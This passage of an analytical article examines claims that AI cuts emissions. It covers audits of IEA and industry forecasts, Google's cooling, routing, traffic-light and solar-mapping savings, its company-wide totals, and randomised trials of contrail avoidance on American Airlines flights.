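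The evidence counts are harder to interpret, because a claim without an academic citation may still be true. In one of Joshi's examples, the IEA reported that AI had cut fuel use by 5% across the fleet of the cruise operator Carnival, citing a website with no named authors. The agency should have found a better reference, but a 5% fuel saving from better operation of ships is not surprising, and someone could check it against Carnival's fuel bills. A more worrying example is the IEA's statement that AI tools could avoid up to 50% of wasted building materials. The reference led to the website of a company that sells construction cost estimates, where Joshi found no evidence for the number.

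The counts also give a claim about a single factory the same weight as one about a national grid, so the 26% does not mean that academic work supports 26% of the promised emissions cuts. Joshi checked whether each claim cited a published paper but did not assess the paper's quality.

Joshi did not examine the mathematical models behind the global totals, but argues that the audit's findings cast doubt on them because many models build on the same examples. This argument is fair for the IEA's scenario, which scales up known applications, but weaker for *Green and intelligent*, where the largest savings come from assumptions about load factors and food. Joshi's conclusion that the case for a net benefit "lacks any credible basis" therefore goes further than the counts support. They show that prominent organisations often make these claims with weak evidence or none, which leaves the size of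 the savings unknown.

The audit also contains mistakes. Joshi writes that Stern and colleagues claimed a 36% reduction in global emissions. They actually wrote that, in the three sectors they studied, AI could close 36% of the gap between business as usual and a much more ambitious path. The reduction they estimated is at most about a tenth of global emissions.

Joshi's announcement of *The AI climate hoax* lists the supporting organisations, which include Beyond Fossil Fuels, Stand.earth and Friends of the Earth US. These groups campaign against fossil fuels or corporate polluters, and the title makes the intended message clear. However, Joshi published the raw data, so anyone who distrusts the coding can redo it, whereas Systemiq has not made it possible to redo the modelling in *Green and intelligent*.

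A Google spokesperson responded to the criticism by saying that the company's estimates follow "a robust substantiation process grounded in the best available science", according to a *Guardian* article that e-mc2.gr republished as *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*. Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond. In the reply, Google's spokesperson referred to the company's own estimated reductions and did not explain why Google had spent years repeating the 5–10% figure.

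### An earlier forecast that has come due

The technology industry was making such forecasts long before the AI boom. In 2008 the Global e-Sustainability Initiative (GeSI), an association of telecommunications and technology companies, published *SMART 2020* with the non-profit Climate Group. Using analysis by the consultancy McKinsey, they estimated that digital technology could cut emissions by 7.8 billion tonnes of CO2e in 2020. This was 15% of the roughly 52 billion tonnes expected that year without the savings, and more than five times the industry's own projected footprint. Much of the reduction was to come from smarter electricity grids, buildings, freight transport and industrial motors, which are also prominent in today's forecasts for AI.

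GeSI's later estimates were higher. A 2012 update, with analysis by BCG, raised the potential saving for 2020 to 9.1 billion tonnes. In 2015 *SMARTer2030*, with analysis by Accenture, put the potential saving for 2030 at 12 billion tonnes. That would be 20% of world emissions, enough to hold them at their 2015 level.

If the savings forecast in 2008 had happened and everything else had gone as expected, the world would have emitted about 44 billion tonnes in 2020. Degot and colleagues soon afterwards estimated actual emissions at about 53 billion tonnes, roughly what GeSI had expected without the digital savings.

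Digital technology may still have reduced emissions. Economies may have grown differently from the forecast, inventories count emissions differently, and without the software the total might have been higher still. A forecast of potential is also very hard to refute, because if emissions rise, its defenders can always answer that people did not adopt the technology widely enough. A proper test would have to count the grids, buildings and lorries where each tool was used and compare their energy use with that of similar ones without it.

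Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues reviewed the industry's forecasts in *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT* (2021) and doubted that efficiency gains from digital technology would reduce emissions without limits on total emissions. They pointed out that digital technology had spread and become more efficient for decades while global emissions kept growing. *SMARTer2030*, which has the same deadline as the BCG and Google figure, said digital technology could hold world emissions at their 2015 level, but they are now higher.

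## Google's reported savings from cooling, route planning and solar maps

Google publishes savings for individual products, which makes its claims easier to check than a global forecast. Engineers measured some of these savings by running the same cooling plant with and without AI and comparing the energy use. For others, Google estimates how much its customers' emissions fell and credits its product with having "enabled" the reduction. (These are avoided emissions, not the enabled emissions in the net-effect formula.) The measured savings are modest and fairly well supported, while the estimated ones are much larger and depend heavily on how much of other people's work Google counts.

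### Cooling Google's own data centres

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. The best settings for this equipment change with the weather and the servers' workload, and each machine affects the others, so fixed rules usually waste some energy.

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that DeepMind built to recommend settings for Google's data centres. Engineers trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently a data centre would run under different settings. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out settings that would push the equipment past its limits. Human operators decided whether to use the recommended settings.

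The engineers tested this in a working data centre by turning the recommendations on and off. They reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling, and a 15% cut in "overall PUE overhead". PUE stands for *power usage effectiveness*:

PUE = total energy of the data centre ÷ energy used by its computers

At a PUE of 1.12, every 100 units of electricity for computing need another 12 for cooling, power losses and everything else. Evans and Gao did not give the test site's PUE, but 1.12 was roughly the average for Google's data centres at the time. Cutting an overhead of 12 units by 15% saves 1.8 units out of 112:

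0.15 × 0.12 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.6%

The same saving can be expressed as 40% of the cooling energy, 15% of the overhead or about 1.6% of the data centre's total electricity use. Reading the 15% as a share of the total overstates the saving by a factor of about nine.

The saving would be larger at a less efficient site. A 2025 industry survey found an average PUE of 1.54, and at that level the same 15% reduction would save about 5% of total electricity. But such a site could probably also make cheaper improvements, such as better airflow or newer chillers.

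By 2018, Google's AI was controlling data centre cooling equipment directly, because operators had found it too much work to carry out its recommendations by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads the sensors every five minutes, discards actions whose effects it cannot predict confidently, and sends the best remaining action to the data centre. A local controller checks that action against its own safety limits, and the operators can take back control at any time. The saving in energy per unit of cooling rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later.

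Gamble and Gao measured that 30% against the plant's performance before AI control, which is a weaker comparison than switching the system on and off. Weather, equipment and operators change from year to year. The operators also said they had learned better habits from the earlier system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. They could presumably have kept those habits without the AI, so the 30% may include some savings that no longer depended on it.

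Google can now save little more electricity by improving cooling. Its data centres' average PUE has fallen to 1.09, so everything except computing accounts for only about 8% of their electricity. The company's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025, according to Brandt's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026), and even a cooling system that used no electricity would have offset only a fraction of that growth.

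Generative AI has produced a similar saving. Google's *Environmental Report 2025* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on large language models, which found a better way to schedule work across the company's data centres and recovered 0.7% of its computing capacity. Google says this lets it complete more tasks with the same machines. The company can therefore take the gain as extra computing instead of lower electricity use. Such savings can reduce only Google's own footprint, and the same methods would have to work in other people's buildings to avoid emissions elsewhere.

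### Chillers in other people's buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, tested reinforcement learning at two sites. One was a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes what happens and gradually favours the actions that earn a higher reward, which in this case was lower energy use.

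Every five minutes the controller took 50 readings and generated about 100,000 combinations of settings. It predicted the energy use of each and discarded those likely to break limits on conditions such as water temperature. It usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally tried one with a less certain prediction to learn from the result. The engineers retrained it every day on the latest data.

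To compare the AI with Trane's standard rules, the researchers alternated them daily for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each switch, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other. They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. Otherwise, cooler weather on the AI's days would have looked like a saving.

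Under AI control, the cooling plant used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex than under the standard rules, and it kept within the comfort limits about as often. The savings are smaller as a share of a whole building's energy. If the plant used a fifth of a building's electricity, for example, a 13% saving would be 2.6% of the building's total.

The usual saving could be higher or lower than in the trials. Engineers tuned the standard controller beforehand, so the AI had to improve on a better controller than most buildings have. But the trials took place in the months between warm and cool weather, and the AI did best when it was cool and demand was low. In hot weather the chillers run close to full capacity, which leaves fewer choices to optimise. The saving over a whole year could therefore be smaller, especially in hot countries.

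The tuning came before the measurements started, so Luo and colleagues also avoided crediting the AI with improvements that a good engineer could have made without it. A vendor who tunes the system and installs the AI at the same time, then compares the energy bills with last year's, cannot tell how much of the savings came from the AI.

Setting up such a system takes a lot of work. The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and another 24 on conditions in the plant, and building managers had never had to write such limits down precisely. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action, so engineers had to work out which ones were necessary. Sensors also drifted, so the same reading could reflect different conditions in different months. These difficulties help explain why good results at two sites did not quickly lead to adoption at thousands, though they don't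 make the savings doubtful.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on the Trane trials, which it describes as two live experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) proposes a newer design, a controller for four chillers that cool nine buildings at an Australian university. It forecasts each building's demand for the next 24 hours and plans the whole day, but carries out only the first step before planning again with fresh data. This should help with the sudden changes in occupancy that make offices and lecture halls harder to cool than data centres.

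AI control that uses other methods has spread further. The IEA cites a platform that manages heating and cooling in 250,000 European buildings. That figure shows how widely the platform is used, but not how much each building saves. To measure the saving, an operator could run the AI and the ordinary controls on alternate days, as Google and Trane did, which costs little once both are installed.

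### Routes and traffic lights

Google Maps can suggest a more fuel-efficient route when it takes about as long as the fastest one. A model estimates fuel use from traffic, road conditions and the type of engine. Diesel cars are generally most efficient on motorways, while hybrid and electric cars do relatively well in city traffic and on hills because they recover energy when they brake. Google estimates that these routes saved more than 2.7 million tonnes of CO2e in 2024, about as much as 630,000 petrol cars emit in a year.

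This is a calculated saving. In an earlier explanation of the method, Google described subtracting the fuel used on the routes drivers chose from the fuel it predicts they would have used on the fastest routes:

saving = predicted fuel on the fastest route − fuel on the chosen route

The company then adjusts for factors such as the mix of vehicles on the road and the emissions from producing fuel. But it can't measure fuel use directly in most of its users' cars, so it relies on estimates. Small errors in these estimates matter because the saving is a small difference between two similar numbers. Suppose the model predicts 2.00 litres for the fastest route and 1.90 for the alternative, a saving of 0.10 litres. If it overestimates fuel use on the fastest route by only 2%, the true figure is 1.96 litres and the saving falls to 0.06. Random errors would mostly cancel out over millions of trips,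 but a consistent error of this kind would not.

It is also uncertain which route drivers would have taken without Google's suggestion. Google assumes they would have taken the fastest one, which is reasonable for many people who follow a navigation app. Others know the area and might have taken the fuel-efficient route anyway. Google could test this by showing the fuel-efficient route to a random half of drivers who agree to share readings from their cars, and comparing the fuel each half used.

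Google's other road project, Green Light, helps cities time their traffic lights. Traffic engineers normally need roadside sensors or manual counts to do this. Green Light instead uses driving patterns from Google Maps to find lights that make cars stop unnecessarily, and recommends changes that the city's engineers can accept or reject. Google says the changes can reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by more than 10% on average.

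Google calculated these percentages itself by comparing traffic before and after the lights were changed in tests in 2022. Such comparisons can mislead when traffic changes for other reasons, such as school holidays or nearby roadworks. Similar junctions with unchanged lights would have made a useful control group.

In any case, the total is tiny. Google estimates that Green Light saved just over 3,000 tonnes of CO2e in 2024, at junctions that handled more than 47 million car rides a month. If traffic was at that level all year, the saving was about 5 grams per ride, roughly what a petrol car emits in 30 metres. Google wants to expand from 20 cities to hundreds, but even a hundredfold increase would save only 0.3 million tonnes a year. That may still be worthwhile, since changing a light's timing costs very little and drivers like to stop less.

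Smoother traffic can also attract more driving, a rebound effect that transport researchers call *induced demand*. It is best known from new and widened roads. Retiming a traffic light saves much less time than adding a lane, so it should attract fewer extra trips. But even a small increase could cancel the benefit, because Google's percentage covers only emissions at the junction, while an extra trip causes emissions along its whole length. If junctions account for a fifth of a trip's emissions, for example, a 10% cut at junctions reduces the trip's emissions by 2%, and about 2% more trips would cancel the saving.

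### Six million tonnes from a map of roofs

Google's Solar API gives other companies' software the size, shape and direction of roofs, how much shade falls on them, and how many hours of sunlight they get. Google has used machine learning and images taken from above to map nearly 540 million buildings in more than 40 countries. Solar panel installers can use the data to plan a system and quote a price before visiting the house.

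In its 2025 report, Google used its solar mapping service to show how AI could have a positive net effect. It estimated that the US solar installations the service supported in 2024 would reduce emissions by about 6 million tonnes over their lifetimes. The computing for the model emitted about 1,000 tonnes that year, so Google put the reduction at about 6,000 times the emissions from the computing.

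Google's figure of 6 million tonnes covers reductions from "solar panels installed by our partners using the Solar API". It includes emissions avoided by systems that installers would have fitted in the same way without Google's data. Isolating the tool's effect would require knowing how many installations happened because of it, or how much larger or better placed it made the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that installers using the service put panels on 100,000 roofs. In 99,000 cases, the owners had already decided to install panels, and without the service the installer would have measured the roof with a drone or a tape measure. The other 1,000 owners would have given up without a quick, accurate quote. If each roof reduces emissions by the same amount, the service caused 1% of the reduction. The table shows how the result changes with that percentage.

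| Share caused by the tool | Lifetime saving (tonnes of CO2e) | Saving compared with computing emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,000,000 | 6,000 times |
| 10% | 600,000 | 600 times |
| 1% | 60,000 | 60 times |

Even if the tool caused only 1% of the savings Google counts, that would far exceed the 1,000 tonnes emitted by its computing. It would break even if it caused one in every 6,000 tonnes of those savings, so it very probably does more good than harm. Objections to its electricity use would therefore be misplaced. Google's comparison doesn't show whether the benefit is closer to 60,000 tonnes or 6 million.

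Google also compares the emissions from one year of computing with the savings from decades of solar power. This is fairer than it might look, because panels installed on a roof assessed in 2024 will produce electricity long afterwards. On what Google calls an annual basis, the saving for 2024 is 0.6 million tonnes, which would reduce every number in the table to a tenth. At 1%, the service's savings would still be six times its emissions.

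The percentages in the table concern additionality. Attribution is another problem. The homeowner, the panel maker and the installer could each claim the same 6 million tonnes. So could the US government, which in 2024 gave buyers a tax credit worth 30% of the cost.

Google has added buildings to the map in stages, including 125 million in 2024, so researchers could estimate the tool's effect by comparing the growth of solar installations in newly mapped areas with growth in similar areas not yet mapped. Faster growth in the newly mapped areas would be reasonable evidence that the tool led to extra solar power.

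### Google's company-wide total

Google estimated that five of its products enabled others to cut their emissions by a total of 26 million tonnes in 2024. It presented this figure alongside its own emissions of 11.5 million tonnes, as if it had prevented more than twice as much as it emitted.

Most of the total comes from products other than those Google describes at greatest length. The largest contributor is Google Earth Pro, a mapping program that wind and solar developers use to choose sites and plan layouts. Google attributes its usefulness to flood plain maps, terrain data and old satellite images, which can hardly be called AI. Like the Solar API, it is one of many tools used in projects that also depend on investors, engineers and permits.

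The last column below shows the result if the other estimates are correct but these two solar and wind planning tools caused 10% of the reductions Google credits to them.

| Product | Google's estimate for 2024 (million tonnes) | With 10% for planning tools (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Earth Pro | 15 | 1.5 |
| Nest thermostats | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Fuel-efficient routing | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Solar API (annual basis) | 0.6 | 0.06 |
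| Green Light | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Sum | 26.7 | 12.7 |

The 10% is only an illustration, but this change halves the total. Most of what remains comes from Nest thermostats, which learn a household's habits and turn down the heating or cooling when they can. That estimate also depends on an assumption about how people would have set an ordinary thermostat.

In June 2026 Google reported a total of 41 million tonnes for 2025, up from 26 million. Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, called this roughly three times the company's own emissions. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) covers nine products instead of five. The additions are Waymo's self-driving cars, the solar provider Ignite Energy Access, alternative route suggestions and Google's contrail work. Brandt's announcement gives only the combined total, so it doesn't show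 how much of the rise comes from the new products. Google says it is still refining its methods.

Waymo, which like Google is owned by Alphabet, shows how hard it is to credit AI with such reductions. Its cars are electric, and its accounting method counts their driving as 0 grams of CO2 per mile. Waymo says it buys renewable energy to cover charging when possible. But an electric taxi with a human driver would also count as zero under this method, so a saving over petrol taxis comes from the battery rather than the AI.

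The claim of "roughly three times" also depends on which emissions Google counts as its own. Google uses an "ambition-based" footprint, which covers only the emissions included in its climate goals. ESG Dive reports that this footprint excludes some purchases of food, goods and services, and accounts for certificates that Google buys for clean electricity in its supply chain. Alphabet's full inventory is larger, especially under *location-based* accounting, which uses the average emissions of local grids. *Market-based* accounting instead credits the company for the clean power it has contracted to buy.

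| Million tonnes of CO2e | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions Google says it enabled | 26 | 41 |
| "Ambition-based" footprint | 11.5 | about 14 |
| Full inventory, market-based | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| Full inventory, location-based | 23.4 | 31.2 |

The 41 million tonnes are only 1.3 times the footprint in the last row. Location-based figures leave out real investment in clean power, so they may make Google look worse than it is, but market-based figures can make a company look clean while its data centres draw on gas plants at night. Google unsurprisingly chose the most favourable of the three comparisons.

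In June 2026, Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* gave limited assurance, which involves less checking than a full examination, on Alphabet's emissions, energy and water figures. It did not cover the 41 million tonnes of reported savings. Google calls its goal of helping others cut a billion tonnes a year by 2030 "inherently difficult and imprecise to measure", and has acknowledged that its data may be several steps removed from the actions that reduce emissions. Those warnings rarely appear beside the headline number.

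Brandt also says that Google avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in its own operations and supply chain in 2025. Google credits clean energy and efficient hardware and software, and calculates the figure by comparing its actual emissions with a scenario in which it took no action. If that scenario assumes the same amount of computing, it ignores the rebound effect. With less efficient machines, Google would probably have run fewer tasks and so emitted less than the scenario assumes.

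Even if Google's total for these savings were accurate, it would not justify the emissions from the company's new data centres, because the products hardly depend on those data centres. Thermostats that learn a household's routine have been on sale for more than a decade, and the Solar API's model emits about 1,000 tonnes a year, less than 0.01% of Alphabet's full emissions inventory.

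## Rerouting aircraft to avoid contrails

Google's company-wide total for 2025 is the first to include its work on contrails, the white lines that aircraft leave in the sky. Contrails are clouds, so avoiding them reduces warming without cutting greenhouse gases. Aircraft may have to burn a little extra fuel to avoid them. Google and its partners have tested their contrail forecast in a randomised trial on ordinary passenger flights. The trial provides a much better counterfactual than the modelled baselines behind most of the company's other savings.

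### How contrails warm the planet

Jet exhaust contains water vapour and soot. In the cold air at cruising altitude, the vapour condenses on the soot and freezes into ice crystals, forming a contrail. In dry air the crystals soon turn back into vapour and the contrail vanishes. They survive if the air is *supersaturated with respect to ice*, meaning it holds more water vapour than it could if ice were present. Such air can stay clear because it has few particles for the surplus vapour to freeze onto. The exhaust supplies these particles, so the crystals grow and the contrail can spread into a thin sheet that lasts for hours and looks like natural cirrus cloud.

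Supersaturated regions are typically about 150 km wide but only a few hundred metres deep, according to *Feasibility test of per-flight contrail avoidance in commercial aviation* (Sonabend-W, Elkin and colleagues, 2024). An aircraft can therefore usually avoid one by flying slightly higher or lower. Few flights would need to change altitude, because about 2% of flights cause 80% of the yearly warming from contrails, according to simulations cited in *Closing the Loop on Contrail Avoidance with Satellite Verification* (Ghose Chowdhury, 2026).

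Contrails trap heat rising from the ground both day and night. During the day they also reflect sunlight back into space, which offsets part, and sometimes all, of this warming. At night there is no sunlight to reflect, so contrails only have a warming effect.

*Observational constraints on net radiative forcing confirm aviation contrail warming* (Sonabend-W, Geraedts and colleagues, 2026) estimates the overall balance from a year of satellite measurements over the Americas. Because old contrails are hard to tell from cirrus, the Google researchers calculated where the wind had carried the air behind each aircraft over the next 12 hours, rather than trying to identify the contrails themselves. They then compared the heat and sunlight leaving the Earth in places with more and less of this exhaust, after adjusting for weather and natural cloud. For each kilometre flown, contrails trapped about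 51 gigajoules (GJ) of heat and reflected 17 GJ of sunlight, for a net warming of 33.7 GJ (95% interval 20.8 to 47.8). A widely used simulation gave 27.5 GJ for the same flights.

### What machine learning contributes

Ordinary weather forecasts are poor at locating supersaturated air. In one earlier comparison with aircraft measurements, more than 80% of the high-altitude supersaturated regions in a standard weather dataset were wrong. Google's researchers therefore trained a neural network on about 6 million flight segments, each labelled by whether satellite images showed a contrail behind the aircraft. The network learned which combinations of forecast humidity, temperature, wind and cloud tended to precede a visible contrail. At the same rate of detection, its predictions were right about twice as often as those of physics-based models. The network was small, with four hidden layers,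 so its computing emissions should be negligible compared with those of a single flight.

The researchers also use machine learning to check the results. A computer-vision program finds contrails in images from a weather satellite, and a second program calculates where the wind would have carried each aircraft's exhaust. If a contrail stays close enough to one of these paths over several images, the program assigns it to that flight. In tests on simulated contrails, 71% of the flights it identified were correct, rising to 79% when the researchers added a check on altitude.

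### The 2023 test flights

In August 2023, Elkin and Sanekommu announced in *How AI is helping airlines mitigate the climate impact of contrails* that American Airlines pilots had flown 70 test flights using these forecasts and reduced contrails by 54%. Flights that tried to avoid contrails burned 2% more fuel.

*Feasibility test* analyses 44 of these short-haul flights. Each aircraft flew out and back past the same supersaturated region within hours. On one leg, chosen at random, the pilot was to avoid the region by climbing later or descending earlier. Three researchers examined the satellite images without knowing which leg was which. They found contrails on 4 of the 22 avoidance legs and 11 of the other 22. The 54% refers to contrail length per kilometre flown.

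The study was well designed because each pair of flights shared an aircraft and nearly the same weather. But staff had to choose suitable flights by hand about two days ahead, which no airline could do for its whole network. The study also showed that forecasts often give false alarms. Two separate forecasts had predicted contrails for every pair, yet half of the flights whose pilots did not try to avoid contrails left none that the researchers could see.

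### The 2025 trial

The larger trial, which ran from January to May 2025, put the forecast into the software American Airlines already used to plan flights. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The researchers worked for Google, American Airlines, the software company Flightkeys and Contrails.org, a non-profit backed by Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy.

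The trial covered 28 city pairs, such as New York to London, and only eastbound flights to Europe, which mostly fly at night. Every two to three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each pair to the treatment or control group. A flight in either group counted only if its ordinary flight plan had a forecast contrail impact of at least 10 tonnes of CO2e. This left 1,232 flights in the treatment group and 1,172 in the control.

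For each treatment flight, the software also produced a plan that added the warming from contrails to fuel and other costs, at $50 per tonne of CO2e. The plan still crossed some supersaturated air when going around would have cost too much. A dispatcher, the airline employee who plans a flight and shares responsibility for it with the pilot, saw this plan next to the ordinary one and could ignore it. Dispatchers and pilots of control flights saw nothing unusual. The researchers defined the groups to compare before seeing any results, and ran the satellite matching only after the trial ended.

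| Flights | Number | Fall in contrail formation (95% interval) | Estimated fall in warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible treatment flights | 1,232 | 11.6% (2.1–20.3%) | 13.7% |
| Avoidance plan released to the pilot | 190 | 29.5% (9.7–46.0%) | 35.5% |
| Avoidance plan flown | 112 | 62.0% (47.1–75.3%) | 69.3% |

All these reductions are relative to the control group. They are adjusted for aircraft type because 74% of control flights used the Boeing 777, compared with 50% of treatment flights.

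The 11.6% is an *intention-to-treat* result. It compares all the flights assigned to treatment with all those assigned to control, including the many whose dispatchers ignored the avoidance plan. Because flights were assigned at random, the groups should differ beforehand only by chance. The 62% is a *per-protocol* result, which counts only the flights that followed the plan. People decided which flights followed it, possibly for reasons related to contrails.

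Dispatchers told the researchers that they used the avoidance plans less when they were busy and tried not to use them when there was turbulence. Storms can make dispatchers busy and cause turbulence, and may also make contrails more or less likely. In addition, a flight counted as "flown" only if the forecast warming along its actual path was close to that of its plan. A flight that strayed into air with a high contrail forecast could drop out of the group, leaving flights that were more likely to have few contrails.

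To test for such selection, Sankar and colleagues compared each flight's path with the cheapest ordinary plan for that flight. By their forecast, the 112 flights made 49% fewer kilometres of contrails than they would have on their ordinary plans. The interval for this estimate (35–61%) overlaps with the interval for the 62% estimate, so the difference could be due to chance. But the 49% is probably the better guide to what avoidance achieves when pilots carry it out, as long as the forecast is about right on average.

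### Why the whole group improved so much

Only 112 of the 1,232 eligible flights flew the avoidance plan, or 9.1%. If they made 62% fewer contrails and the other flights were unaffected, contrail formation in the whole group should have fallen by

0.62 × 112 ÷ 1,232 ≈ 5.6%

The observed fall was about twice the predicted one. Sankar and colleagues say 7.8% of flights flew the plan, which would lower the prediction to 4.8%. They don't show how they calculated this share, which is 96 of the 1,232 flights. They also write that around half of the released plans were not flown as planned. That fits 96 out of 190 better than 112 out of 190, so both statements may be left over from an earlier count.

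Their totals for observed contrail length show where the fall came from:

| Flights | Number | Contrail length per flight (km) | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 1,172 | 255 | – |
| Avoidance plan flown | 112 | 95 | 54% |
| Plan released but not flown as planned | 78 | 277 | −5% |
| No avoidance plan released | 1,042 | 239 | 51% |

The 78 flights that only partly followed their plans made slightly more contrails than the control flights, so partial compliance does not seem to be the explanation. About half of the fall in contrails came from flights that used ordinary plans.

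The dispatchers' choices don't explain this well either. If they had released avoidance plans mainly for flights with little contrail risk, the remaining flights would have made more contrails than the control group, but they made fewer. Picking the riskiest flights would fit the table, but it conflicts with the comparison with ordinary plans, which implies that the 190 flights with released plans would otherwise have made about 226 km of contrails each, less than the control average.

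The remaining explanation is chance, including chance differences in routes and weather between the groups. The comparison with ordinary plans suggests that the released plans cut contrail length on those 190 flights by 25%, or about 10,700 km. That reduction is only 3.4% of the contrail length the whole treatment group would have produced at the control group's rate. The plans themselves therefore probably reduced the group's contrails by about 3–6%, which is within the published interval of 2.1–20.3%.

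The true uncertainty is probably wider than that interval. Sankar and colleagues calculated the interval and the p-value of 0.011 as if they had assigned each flight to a group separately. But they assigned routes to groups fewer than 200 times, and flights on the same route in the same weeks share much of their weather. A test that shuffled whole routes would probably have given a weaker result.

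### Fuel use and other gaps

Sankar and colleagues found no significant difference in fuel use between the control group and the flights that followed the avoidance plan, which used an estimated 0.02% more fuel (interval from 1.17% less to 1.16% more). In simulations, avoidance increased fuel use by only 0.1–0.2% across an airline's flights, too little for this trial to detect. The whole treatment group used 0.55% less fuel than the control group, a difference that was just statistically significant. Avoiding contrails is unlikely to save fuel, so this is further evidence that the groups differed in other ways.

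*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026) estimates warming instead of measuring it directly, multiplying the observed length of contrails by the average warming that simulations give for that season, latitude and time of day. In the journal's public review, one referee objected that the weather on the day matters far more than these averages, called the warming results "more or less random" and asked for their removal. Sankar replied that most of the variation between flights comes from whether a contrail forms at all, which the satellite observes. The researchers added a second estimate based on the actual weather, in which warming fell by 83% for flights that followed the plan. The reply is reasonable for night flights, because every lasting contrail warms at night, but both estimates still rely on simulation.

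The satellite also misses narrow and faint contrails. In one comparison Sankar and colleagues cite, it showed only 42% of the contrail length visible in sharper images. Faint contrails trap less heat. Another study they cite estimates that contrails visible at some point account for 97% of the heat contrails trap under clear skies. But if avoidance works less well on faint contrails, the total reduction is smaller than the observed one.

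The trial had no satellite coverage east of 30°W, roughly the middle of the Atlantic. The researchers set the forecast to zero there and left that part of each flight out of the results. An aircraft that changed altitude to avoid a contrail in the west could therefore have made another one further east that was not counted.

### Converting hours of warming into tonnes of CO2

A contrail traps heat for hours, while some of the CO2 from the extra fuel stays in the air for centuries. To compare them, the researchers had to convert the contrail's heat into CO2e:

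CO2e = heat trapped by the contrail × 0.42 ÷ heat trapped by one tonne of CO2 over 100 years

The factor of 0.42 allows for changes in the surrounding atmosphere that offset part of the contrail's effect. With these choices, one tonne of CO2e corresponds to 3,360 GJ of contrail heat. Taking the comparison with the control group at face value, each flight that followed the avoidance plan avoided about 8.6 tonnes of CO2e.

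The 100-year period is a convention. Over 20 years, the same flight would save about 32 tonnes, because the contrail's heat arrives within a day, while a tonne of CO2 traps only about a quarter as much heat in 20 years as in 100. But *The climate opportunities and risks of contrail avoidance* (Smith, Grobler and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that heat trapped by contrails raises surface temperature only about 40% as much as the same amount trapped by CO2, even after the adjustment above. That would reduce the 100-year saving to about 3.4 tonnes.

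A Boeing 777 flying from the United States to Europe emits very roughly 160 tonnes of CO2. If avoiding contrails takes 1% more fuel, it adds 1.6 tonnes, which is less than the benefit under all three estimates. At 2%, the extra fuel use found in 2023, the added 3.2 tonnes would cancel almost all of the benefit under the lowest estimate. The choice of metric therefore matters most for flights with weak contrails or long detours. When a strong contrail is forecast at night, avoidance probably helps under any of these metrics.

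### Whether airlines should act now

Smith and colleagues argue that delaying contrail avoidance is riskier than starting it. In their climate model, contrails add 0.054°C to global temperature by 2050 if nobody avoids them, compared with 0.040°C from all of aviation's CO2. If airlines phased in fully effective avoidance between 2035 and 2045, the temperature in 2050 would be 0.044°C lower. If they started ten years later, it would be only 0.010°C lower. They also tested a pessimistic case in which avoidance removes only a quarter of contrail warming and raises fuel use by 0.35%. The warming avoided was still more than 425 times the warming from the extra CO2 in 2050, and 86 times in 2100.

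These ratios are based on temperature in a given year, when most of the extra CO2 is recent and has had little time to cause warming. Buntz (2026), in *Google's AI cut contrails 62% on American Airlines flights*, reports that Google used its own models to estimate the benefit at 20 times the warming from the extra fuel. Either ratio would justify avoiding contrails, but the gap between them shows how much the estimated benefit depends on the method.

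Avoidance is also a long way from full effectiveness. If it removes 49–62% of contrails when pilots carry it out, an airline would have to use it on 40–50% of eligible flights to remove even a quarter of the contrails from those eligible flights overall. In the trial, it was used on 9%. Some of the obstacles look fixable. For example, the software's tools for following the standard Atlantic tracks did not work with avoidance plans, and dispatchers could see contrail regions only from above, although most of the changes were in altitude.

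Other scientists are more cautious. Buntz cites a 2025 paper led by the atmospheric scientist Andreas Petzold, which found that more than 80% of long-lived contrails form inside existing cirrus clouds. These contrails may cause less warming than those in clear sky, and in some conditions they may have a cooling effect. David Lee, who led the most influential assessment of aviation's climate effects, has argued that the uncertainties and trade-offs are too large to treat avoiding contrails as an easy way to limit warming.

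The satellite estimate of 33.7 GJ per kilometre partly addresses Petzold's point, because it covers all air traffic, including flights through cirrus, and still shows net warming. But it is an average for one region, from researchers at a company that promotes contrail avoidance, and it can't show whether a particular contrail warms. This uncertainty is a good reason not to reroute daytime flights on a weak forecast. It is a weaker reason to delay rerouting night flights when the forecast is strong, because the main risk then is wasting a little fuel on a false alarm.

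### What airlines and governments have done since

American Airlines had not made contrail avoidance a routine part of its flight planning when the results came out in March 2026, Newsday reported. An outside expert from the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, said other major airlines had shown "a little bit of pushback". Airlines have little financial reason to reroute flights, since they pay for any extra fuel and nobody charges them for contrails. European rules have required airlines to monitor their non-CO2 climate effects since January 2025, as *Toward Sustainable Aviation* notes, but monitoring does not oblige them to avoid contrails.

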